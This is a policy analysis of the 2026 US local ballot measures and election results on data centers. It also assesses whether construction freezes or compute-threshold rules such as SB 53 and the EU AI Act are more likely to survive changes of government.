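The votes in Wilmington, Ohio, are especially informative because the proposed project was probably already dead. In February, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer. About 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings, perhaps to keep out future developers or to rebuke the council.

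### Why news outlets reported 41 measures

Most news outlets count 41 measures, and none seems to have explained why its count differs from Lundry's 47. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 measures in Ohio, as Lundry does, so the other six must be in other states.

The outlets may have kept using a list from October. *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) had already given the figure on October 21, when the count covered eight states instead of ten. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), combined two national lists with information from county election offices and local news. It also includes rules written to stop a data center, even if the ballot text doesn't mention one. Small towns are easy to miss, particularly in Maine, which doesn't report results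 for local questions.

### Results by type of measure

The side favoring restrictions did best when the question was simply whether people wanted data centers, and worst when it was about a procedure. The table's averages count every town equally, whatever its size.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
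| Votes on a named project or site | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Threshold bans, which apply only above a certain size (usually 25 megawatts) | 14 | 71% |
| Process rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

Only seven of the 47 measures were construction freezes, meaning temporary halts, although *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) calls all 47 moratoriums. All seven were in Maine, so their 74% may reflect Maine as much as the idea of a freeze. Small differences between the other types may not mean much either, because the categories are Lundry's own. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio alone, while Lundry counts four in the whole country.

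The gap between process rules and the other types is too wide to dismiss in this way. Much of it comes from Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the restricting side lost. About 75% of Harwood's 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before approval of large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the average for process rules rises to 57%, still far below the other types. Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for public votes on big developments with 55%. Zoning passed in Sprigg Township, Ohio, with 53% of 627 ballots, a margin of about 40 votes. Without zoning, local officials would have had no control over a proposal to put a data center on the site of a former power station.

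Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's headline that only one town had voted in favor of data centers. That overstates the result in Harwood, where the ballot text didn't mention data centers. Someone could have voted against the rule because it would also slow down a factory or a grain plant.

Lundry argues that the words "data center" on the ballot mattered. The 38 measures with those words averaged 76% for the restricting side, and the nine without them averaged 64%. But five of those nine are the process rules, so the other four must have averaged about 80%. They are probably Wilmington's four rezonings, which residents knew were for data centers. Whether voters know a data center is at stake seems to matter more than whether the ballot contains the words.

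### What the process rules suggest about technical limits

Compute thresholds are also process rules, since they forbid nothing by themselves. The weak results for process rules suggest that a compute threshold might do poorly in a popular vote, especially if the ballot text described only the procedure. This inference is based on five small local votes and could easily be wrong. The rules in those votes covered many kinds of development, and zoning is unpopular in some rural areas for reasons unrelated to data centers.

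By contrast, surveys by Third Way and DHM Research found very high support for AI safety standards and tests. Those questions named powerful AI models as their target, while the process rules on the ballot named none, which may explain the difference. Perry's measure fits this explanation. It sets a dry financial condition, requiring a hyperscale (very large) data center to post a bond before it can get a tax break, but it names data centers and passed with 87% of the vote.

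The 14 threshold bans are a closer parallel to a compute cap, since they forbid anything above a number in a technical unit. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio all banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Few of their residents could probably say how much 25 megawatts is, yet threshold bans did only seven points worse on average than bans on data centers of any size. A technical number evidently doesn't put many voters off when they already dislike what it limits. The same may be true of 10^26 FLOP, but only if voters connect the figure with something they dislike, and no local vote could test this.

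### Did data centers change votes for office?

In three large surveys of people who voted, most didn't want a data center nearby. In the exit polls by NBC News and CBS News, 76% opposed one in their community. The two networks have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so the results may not be independent. About three-quarters were also opposed in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

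It is harder to establish whether this opposition affected how people voted, and the answer depends heavily on the question.

| Survey | Answer about data centers | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
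| TrueDot, asked first whether there was any influence | Influenced the vote | 33% |
| TrueDot | Most important issue | 3% |

The NBC and AP surveys agree closely on the share of voters who called the issue crucial, even though NBC's 56% and AP's one in four look contradictory. CBS also found that the issue was a major factor for more than half of voters. NBC's question seems to have covered "AI and data centers" together, so some of the 56% may have been thinking of AI rather than data centers.

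The survey firm TrueDot tested the effect of question wording in an October 29 poll of 1,952 registered voters, whom it randomly split into two halves. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% of all respondents said data centers influenced their vote. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance could account for about four points of the 24-point gap.

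The first version of the question implies that data centers had some influence, and many people will agree out of politeness. The second makes it easy to say "no", so it may miss people for whom data centers were a minor consideration. The true share is presumably between the two. NBC's result is almost the same as TrueDot's first, which suggests that it too would have been much lower if voters had first been offered an easy way to say that the issue didn't matter.

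OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and would benefit if politicians thought data centers were unimportant to voters. That is a reason to be careful with its finding that 3% named data centers as their most important issue, ranking them 14th of 15. But the figure was also 3% in an October NBC News poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The sponsorship matters even less for the wording experiment, because any bias in the sample would have affected both halves alike.

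Other issues mattered more to voters than data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement were each named by more than 70%. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10% chose data centers and 38% chose the economy.

Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This doesn't show that the issue won Democrats any votes, because Democrats were already more opposed. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) covers a Hart Research exit poll, publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which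 Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, though a party can have the better reputation on an issue without gaining votes from it.

Napolitan News Service (2026) tested the choice more directly in May by asking 1,000 registered voters about two hypothetical candidates. The one who would ban new data centers because of their energy and water use got 41%, and the one who would build them for jobs and tax revenue got 42%. The sample was unusually friendly to data centers, with 49% in favor of one in their community and 40% opposed, so the candidate with the ban would probably have done better by November. Still, the ban attracted hardly anyone who wasn't already opposed.

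### Ohio, Texas and other races

ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads featuring data centers. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican Sen. Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, a memo from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had reportedly described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Democrat Amy Acton also won the state's governor's race.

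In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Gov. Greg Abbott. When Hinojosa began campaigning in 2025, candidates weren't talking about data centers, according to Fortune (2026). By July 2026, worries about ranchland and water were dividing the conservative rural areas that usually offset the Democratic vote in the cities. Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass protections. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which was projected to cost the state close to $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

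But both candidates in Texas wanted to restrict data centers. By the time of the vote, Abbott also wanted to end the tax breaks and had told regulators to deny a grid connection to any project that didn't pay for its own electricity infrastructure or that took water from communities, according to a spokesperson quoted in Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*. The choice was closer to the one in the forced-choice polls, where respondents preferred guardrails to a moratorium by more than two to one. Hinojosa won even though she supported a moratorium. Perhaps data centers didn't decide the race, or perhaps voters doubted that Abbott would follow through. Hinojosa's campaign encouraged that doubt, arguing in Gina for Texas' *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026) that "guidelines from the governor aren't laws".

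Democrats who took hard lines on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after running ads attacking the incumbent as "Data Center Darline". Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues that a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district also suggests that the issue played a part.

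Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026 and led on almost every issue, so some candidates who attacked data centers would have won anyway. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records favorable to the AI industry. Congressional Republicans as a whole lean toward the industry on data centers, by Newsweek's scale, so this figure is hard to interpret without the matching share for those who kept their seats.

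Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the ads no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats may instead have used these ads mainly in difficult districts, where any Democrat would have done worse. A better test would compare places where a developer had proposed a data center with similar places nearby where none had been proposed.

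### Where the winners stand

Data Center Watch tracked the public positions of candidates for Congress and selected candidates for governor. Its report, *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), uses preliminary results from November 4, when several races were still undecided.

| Position on data centers | Elected to Congress (393) | Elected governors (34) |
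|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 16% | 35% |
| Regulation or conditions | 62% | 59% |
| Among Democrats, ban or moratorium | 23% | 50% |
| Among Republicans, ban or moratorium | 3% | 8% |

Only three of the 393 members of Congress actively supported development and had no restrictive position on record. Yet the winners were much less willing to stop construction than the public is in yes-or-no polls. Their positions look more like the results of the forced-choice polls.

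The 16% is 61 people, 57 of whom won House seats. A House majority is 218. Data Center Watch counts support for a ban or moratorium at any level of government, so some of the 57 may want a pause in one state but oppose Sanders's bill for a national freeze.

The 35% figure for governors represents 12 people. The only Republican among them is Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who has proposed including a temporary pause in the state's 2027 budget. Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse* cites a lower count from Bloomberg, which found nine governors or governors-elect who have promised or imposed pauses. How much each can do depends on the powers of the office.

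### Was an AI pause on any ballot?

No compute cap or AI pause appears to have been on a ballot in November. Lundry's tracker covers only data centers, so it wouldn't have listed one, but the post-election coverage doesn't seem to mention one either. A town can refuse to rezone land for a data center, but a limit on training would need a state or federal law to have much effect. About half the states let citizens put proposed laws on the statewide ballot, so a vote on a compute cap is possible in principle.

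A compute cap or an AI pause does not seem to have been a central issue in any of the prominent races. One reason may be that a Democrat could draw a contrast with a Republican opponent more easily on data centers than on AI safety. In Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress, Democrats and Republicans had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and party predicted a member's position only on data centers. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

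Republican candidates would also have found less support among President Trump's supporters for pausing advanced AI development than for opposing a local data center. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of people who identify with the MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. In the same group, 40% opposed a data center within ten miles of their home and 29% favored one.

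### An election about bills?

Lundry's reading is that 2026 was an election about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem "voters could see". Nobody could vote against grocery prices, but people could vote against a large campus next to their subdivision, especially if they expected it to raise their electricity bill. On this view the landslides on local ballots had little to do with AI. (David Krueger, an AI researcher, reads the vote as being about AI itself.)

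There is good evidence that prices dominated the election. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, and on the eve of the vote it led jobs and the economy by 19 points. Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Many people connect data centers with those costs. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters thought a nearby data center would make their electricity more expensive. About 80% of people who have lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their electric bill had gone up.

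Affordability does less to explain why people object to data centers in particular. Opponents who gave Gallup reasons in their own words mentioned resource use far more often than higher bills. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown. In an AP-NORC poll described in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier, with most of the increase among Democrats.

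Some of the anger is about who gets to decide. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. The same complaint would explain why residents of Ashville, Ohio, overturned their village's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant, by about the same margin as in Wilmington.

A local ban is also a poor way to keep electricity bills down. Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and power plants over a large territory, so residents of a town that turns away a data center may pay about the same if the developer builds in the next county. Voters may not know this, or may hope that enough bans together will hold bills down. But a ban reliably prevents noise, traffic and loss of farmland, and people who voted for one mainly for those reasons would have no reason to change their minds if their bills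 fell.

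## Which instrument survives a change of government?

The Trump administration dropped both federal compute rules within four months of the president's return to office in January 2025, while the rules passed by lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union are still law. Construction freezes have not yet faced a comparable change of government. Most date from 2026, and the first new governors to inherit one take office in January 2027. So far, whether lawmakers passed a measure seems to matter more to its survival than whether it limits buildings or computation.

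The compute rules adopted so far either require reporting or publication above a threshold or control exports, and none of them caps training compute. A cap would cost developers much more, so they would try harder to get rid of it. The record of the existing rules therefore probably overstates how durable a cap would be.

### Compute rules since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other Biden actions.

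Biden's Commerce Department had issued a second rule a week earlier. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and it required a license to export unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The chip limits came closer to a cap on training compute than any other rule discussed here, though they applied only abroad. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

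California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and a shutdown capability for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 figure but requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act was similarly softened before Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

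| Compute rule | Legal form | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty above 10^26 FLOP, October 2023 | Presidential order | The next president | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | State bill | The governor, by veto | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Chip export rule, January 2025 | Federal regulation | The Commerce Department | The department dropped it in May 2025 |
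| SB 53, September 2025 | State law | California's legislature and governor, or Congress | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | State law | New York's legislature and governor, or Congress | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| AI Act threshold of 10^25 FLOP, 2024 | EU regulation | The European Commission, Parliament and member states together | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

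The EU's compute threshold has already outlasted one political change. The European elections of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, and a new Commission took office that December with a plan to cut regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, but left the compute threshold unchanged.

The 10^26 figure has also outlasted the order that introduced it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal testing program in S. 2938 all use it. A president can end a reporting duty in a day, but state lawmakers can copy the definition, and a later president can restore the duty just as quickly.

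### Statewide freezes

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide freeze. LD 307 would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for about 18 months, until November 1, 2027. Gov. Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 over one project, a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In a message published by the Maine governor's office (2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the Jay project.

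The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). The project's backers expected 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and a town, a county commission and a chamber of commerce had all asked for the exemption. Any place that wants a data center can become an obstacle to a statewide freeze, and in Maine one such place was enough to defeat it.

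After the bill failed, two of its supporters announced on November 12 that they would bring a new plan to regulate data centers to the next legislature (Butts (2026), *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). In early December, a state panel recommended rules that would take away several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd (2026), *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). Mills leaves office in January, so another governor will decide on whatever passes.

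In June 2026, New York's legislature also passed a one-year freeze on data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Hochul chose not to sign it and instead issued Executive Order 62 on July 14. The order pauses certain environmental permits for a year, and only for data centers above 50 megawatts, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. This freeze is narrower, and a governor can end it without anyone else's approval. It still mattered, because more than 12 gigawatts of large projects were seeking grid connections in the state at the time, according to a count cited in Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

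Texas acted through letters and instructions. On August 3, Gov. Greg Abbott wrote to the utility regulator and the grid operator, telling them to approve no more data centers until they had audited every project waiting for a connection (Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026)). In September, he told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits. The Texas Tribune reported that the advocacy group Public Citizen later said the commission had not stopped.

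Two Democratic governors also acted without their legislatures. In August, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order restricting data center development after a proposal stalled in the legislature, according to Zimmermann (2026), *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*. Tina Kotek of Oregon asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a request that DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

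No state appears to have written a construction freeze into law, although lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers by July. The statewide pauses that took effect came from governors and are legally about as fragile as Biden's order was, but they have broader political support. Abbott, a Republican, called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 and was halting permits less than a year later.

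### Local freezes and their end dates

Cities and counties have imposed many more freezes than states have, and those freezes have met more legal trouble.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham County, North Carolina | February 11 | 12 months | A developer sued; due to end in February 2027 |
| Lowell, Massachusetts | March | 360 days | The owner of an existing data center won an exemption; due to end around March 2027 |
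| Hill County, Texas | May 12 | Up to one year | The county repealed it on June 4 |
| Imperial County, California | June 16 | 45 days, later extended | A court struck it down by September 22 |
| Seven Maine towns | November 3 | Temporary | Newly adopted |
| North Berwick, Maine | November 3 | Permanent | Newly adopted |

Hill County's freeze lasted 23 days. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power, and a developer sued for $100 million. The commissioners voted unanimously to replace the freeze with a checklist for developers. KXXV reported that the county also paid $100,000 toward the developer's legal fees. Even so, Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, told Goldenstein (2026) that the freeze had succeeded because some of the less honest projects left and the county gained time to write the checklist.

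Imperial County had the power to impose a data center freeze but used an emergency procedure. Its board approved the freeze unanimously in June after months of public pressure (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). California law allows an emergency freeze only against a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The court found too little evidence of such a threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*), and the county began drafting a new version. The board had already extended the original 45-day term (Trellis, *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*), so the freeze was renewed and struck down within about three months.

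In the other two lawsuits, developers relied on investments or plans that predated the freeze. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company suing the county says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project and already had "vested rights" to build. In its *Complaint* (2026), the company accuses the county of giving in to community pressure. In Lowell, the data center's owner sued and reached an agreement that lets it go ahead with expansion plans older than the ban (GBH (2026)). A freeze with enough such exemptions stops only projects that nobody has started.

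These four cases overstate how often local freezes fail, because a freeze that no developer challenges rarely makes the news. Seattle adopted a temporary ban on new data center sites while it studies their effects, and WilmerHale mentions no lawsuit there. Washington State law limits such bans to six months, or a year if the city has a work plan for its studies. The city can renew a ban for six months at a time if it holds a public hearing and makes new findings of fact before each renewal.

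Most of the 2026 freezes haven't reached their end dates, so it is too early to say how many will lapse. WilmerHale notes that many moratoriums end once a local government has adopted permanent rules on matters such as noise, water and distance from homes. An expired freeze may therefore have achieved what its supporters wanted. WilmerHale advises developers to watch the permanent rules more closely than the freeze itself.

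### What makes a measure last

The simplest predictor of whether a measure will last is how many people must agree to end it. One president could revoke Biden's order. Repealing SB 53 would take majorities in both chambers of California's legislature and the governor's signature, or two-thirds majorities without it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but SB 53 stays in force without any action by his successor. Measures adopted by local voters can be even harder to repeal. Under California's election code, a city council generally cannot repeal an ordinance that voters adopted, so undoing Alhambra's ban, which voters confirmed in November, would take another public vote.

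An end date makes a freeze less likely to survive a change of government. Opponents of a permanent law must win a vote to repeal it, whereas opponents of a one-year freeze only have to block its renewal. But end dates also help freezes pass and may help them in court. Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Hill County was on "good grounds" partly because its freeze had an end date, though that wasn't enough to save it. Some older moratoriums on nuclear plants lasted for decades because they were set to end when a condition was met instead of on a date, and the Moratorium Act in Congress does the same.

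In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik looked beyond legal obstacles and followed American reforms after Congress passed them, including several that helped the general public at the expense of organized interests. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and the old ones rebuilt their networks, so few companies had much to gain from restoring regulation. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but it eroded because the committees that had created the loopholes kept their power to create more. A 1996 law to reduce farm subsidies did worse, since Congress restored payments as soon as crop prices fell.

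Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old arrangement and gives people a reason to invest in the new one. A temporary freeze does neither, because the permit office stays open for other business and a developer who owns land near a substation can wait a year. Permanent siting rules could do better, because a company that has paid for its own grid connection does not want the next one to connect for free.

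SB 53 may also build this kind of support, because companies that have hired people to write safety frameworks lose little if the law stays in place. They might even defend it against a stricter or less familiar one. A cap would erode their support, because it would bar them from using chips they already have for a larger training run, and each new data center would increase what they give up by complying.

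Patashnik's cases also suggest that a law is safer if its supporters notice attempts to weaken it. Hardly anyone outside the field could have noticed the end of the 10^26 reporting duty, because it changed nothing that voters see. Residents would notice the end of a freeze when survey stakes and trucks appeared, though by then a developer might already have the permits. In Texas, an advocacy group had to point out that permits were still being issued, and a compute cap would depend entirely on such groups to notice attempts to weaken it.

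A cap also has to stay in force continuously to achieve its purpose, whereas a construction freeze can lapse briefly and still delay most construction. If a government repealed a freeze, companies would still need a year or more to build a large site, and a new government could stop them midway. If it repealed a cap, a developer with 100 megawatts of H100 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. A later government could restore the cap, but the model would already exist, and if the developer had released it for download, no government could recall it.

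### The governors taking office in January

In Texas, the change of government should strengthen the freeze. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on all new permits until the legislature requires union labor, ends subsidies and makes companies prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). Her campaign argues in *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that a governor can impose such a halt by emergency executive order.

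That claim could easily end up in court. Texas's emergency powers law differs from California's, but a judge might ask what the emergency is, the same question as in Imperial County. Hinojosa will also depend on officials whom Abbott appointed, because members of the utility and environmental commissions serve staggered six-year terms and a new governor can't replace most of them at once.

The Texas legislature convenes in January 2027 and normally meets for only 140 days every two years. The state's utility regulator plans to ask it for more authority over data centers (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). If lawmakers adjourn without passing Hinojosa's protections, the governor will have to call a special session, extend the halt until 2029, or drop it. A halt that ends only when another body acts could last much longer than its supporters expected, which would give developers a stronger case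 against it.

Georgia, Ohio and Michigan also elected governors who, according to Data Center Watch, have called for "development pauses or conditional restrictions", which could mean anything from a full freeze to a rule on electric bills. Data Center Watch cautions that the results will depend on legislation and on each governor's powers. Those powers vary widely. In Georgia, voters elect the commission that regulates electric utilities, so the governor can't simply tell it to stop approving service to data centers. In Michigan, legislators have already introduced a milder alternative, which would block local approvals and grid connections until a developer signs a binding agreement with the community.

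The freeze proposed by New Hampshire Gov. Kelly Ayotte may be the most durable of the group, though it would be temporary. She wants to include it in the state budget, which the legislature has to pass, so it would have the force of a statute, and opponents would have to bargain over it along with funding for schools and roads.

### Preemption of state AI laws and of local siting

A higher level of government can override a measure even if the government that passed it stays in power. Republicans in Congress have tried to do this to state AI laws since 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it found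 too burdensome.

The same order called for a draft law to override state AI rules, with several exceptions, including one for state rules on data center infrastructure other than general permitting reforms. At that point, the White House wanted to override laws like SB 53 but leave most decisions about data center construction to the states. The override would have covered a state cap on training compute.

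Some Democrats were willing to override state AI laws in exchange for federal requirements on developers. On June 4, 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and subjected the largest developers to audits twice a year (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Hashim and colleagues found that by early December, the three leading bills on frontier AI, including a revised one from Trahan, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

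Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by December 2026. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI rules without an act of Congress, and it has contested every federal attempt since the 2025 order (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This is generally right, because an executive order cannot override a valid state law by itself. But lawsuits and threats to funding can make a small state hesitate to pass a cap.

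Local control over data center sites also stands. Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (The White House, 2025), speeds up federal permits and opens federal land to data centers, but it doesn't change local zoning on private land. Trump's power proved limited a year later, when he called New York's pause a "terrible decision" and demanded that Hochul reverse it. She refused within hours, according to Stan's *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (2026), and the pause stayed in place.

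Pressure on the administration to go further has grown since the election. In the November op-ed *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argued that the president already has the legal tools to override state freezes and should use them quickly. WilmerHale expects developers to try several arguments under federal law in court, including that a freeze interferes with interstate commerce or with federal control of wholesale electricity. No ruling has settled these questions yet.

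Congress could restrict local freezes by statute, as it restricted local control over cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Under that act, local governments keep their zoning power but may not reject a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers might let towns regulate noise and setbacks but forbid outright bans. State legislatures are probably the more immediate threat to local freezes. Towns and counties generally have only the powers their state gives them, so one state law could cancel dozens of local bans at once, including some that voters approved.

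### A Democratic Congress under President Trump

Neither a national freeze nor a national cap is likely to become law before January 2029. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Data Center Watch counted 57 House winners who supported any ban or moratorium.

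Democrats can, however, stop Republicans from passing a statute that overrides state laws. This protects SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than anything in their own texts, and it would also protect a state compute cap such as the one California's SB 27 might create. The protection could fail if Democrats accepted preemption in exchange for a federal standard. Smith (2026) expects the state patchwork to continue but thinks the midterms could bring such a standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lawfare). If it replaced state rules, a reporting threshold would probably survive in some form, because the federal bills already use one, but a state cap would be an obvious concession.

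A president elected in 2028 could undo Trump's executive orders as easily as Trump undid Biden's. The new president could restore the requirement to report training runs above 10^26 operations on the first day in office, or withdraw federal help for data center construction. Ordering a cap on training compute would be harder. The Defense Production Act gave Biden a basis for demanding information, but no existing law so clearly lets a president forbid private training runs.

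A future Congress that wanted a compute cap to last would have to choose between setting the number in statute and leaving it to an agency. If Congress wrote 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP into the statute, a hostile president could enforce the cap weakly but could not legally change it. The number would also go out of date as training methods improved. If an agency set the number, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, officials could keep it current, but the next president's appointees could raise it until it no longer restricted anything. A construction freeze faces less of this trade-off because a ban on new buildings needs less regular revision, although its size limit in megawatts would allow more computation as chips improve.

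## What happens when the energy grievance is met?

If a developer pays for its own power plant and power lines, a construction freeze meant to protect household bills loses much of its purpose, and the data center still gets built. Paying these costs doesn't limit how much computation the chips can do. By the earlier arithmetic for Nvidia's H100, a one-gigawatt site could finish a training run at Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days. The most prominent offers to cover power costs have so far been voluntary, and opposition has kept growing since the White House announced the best known of them in March 2026.

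### How a data center affects household bills

A new data center can push other customers' bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws about 114 megawatts around the clock adds another billion kilowatt-hours. If the utility has spare capacity and its costs hardly change, the average falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility must spend another $200 million a year on plants and lines, and charges everyone the same rate, the average rises to 10.9 cents. But if the data center pays the whole $200 million, everyone else still pays 10 cents.

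Until recently, the first case seems to have been common. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because utilities there spread their fixed costs over more sales. The researchers traced most of the increases to other causes, including replacing old equipment, wildfires and storms, and natural gas prices. They cautioned that the pattern might not continue once growth requires expensive new plants.

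In some places it has probably ended already. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants for promising to be available. In most of the region the price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second auction's cost, or 63%, to existing and expected data centers.

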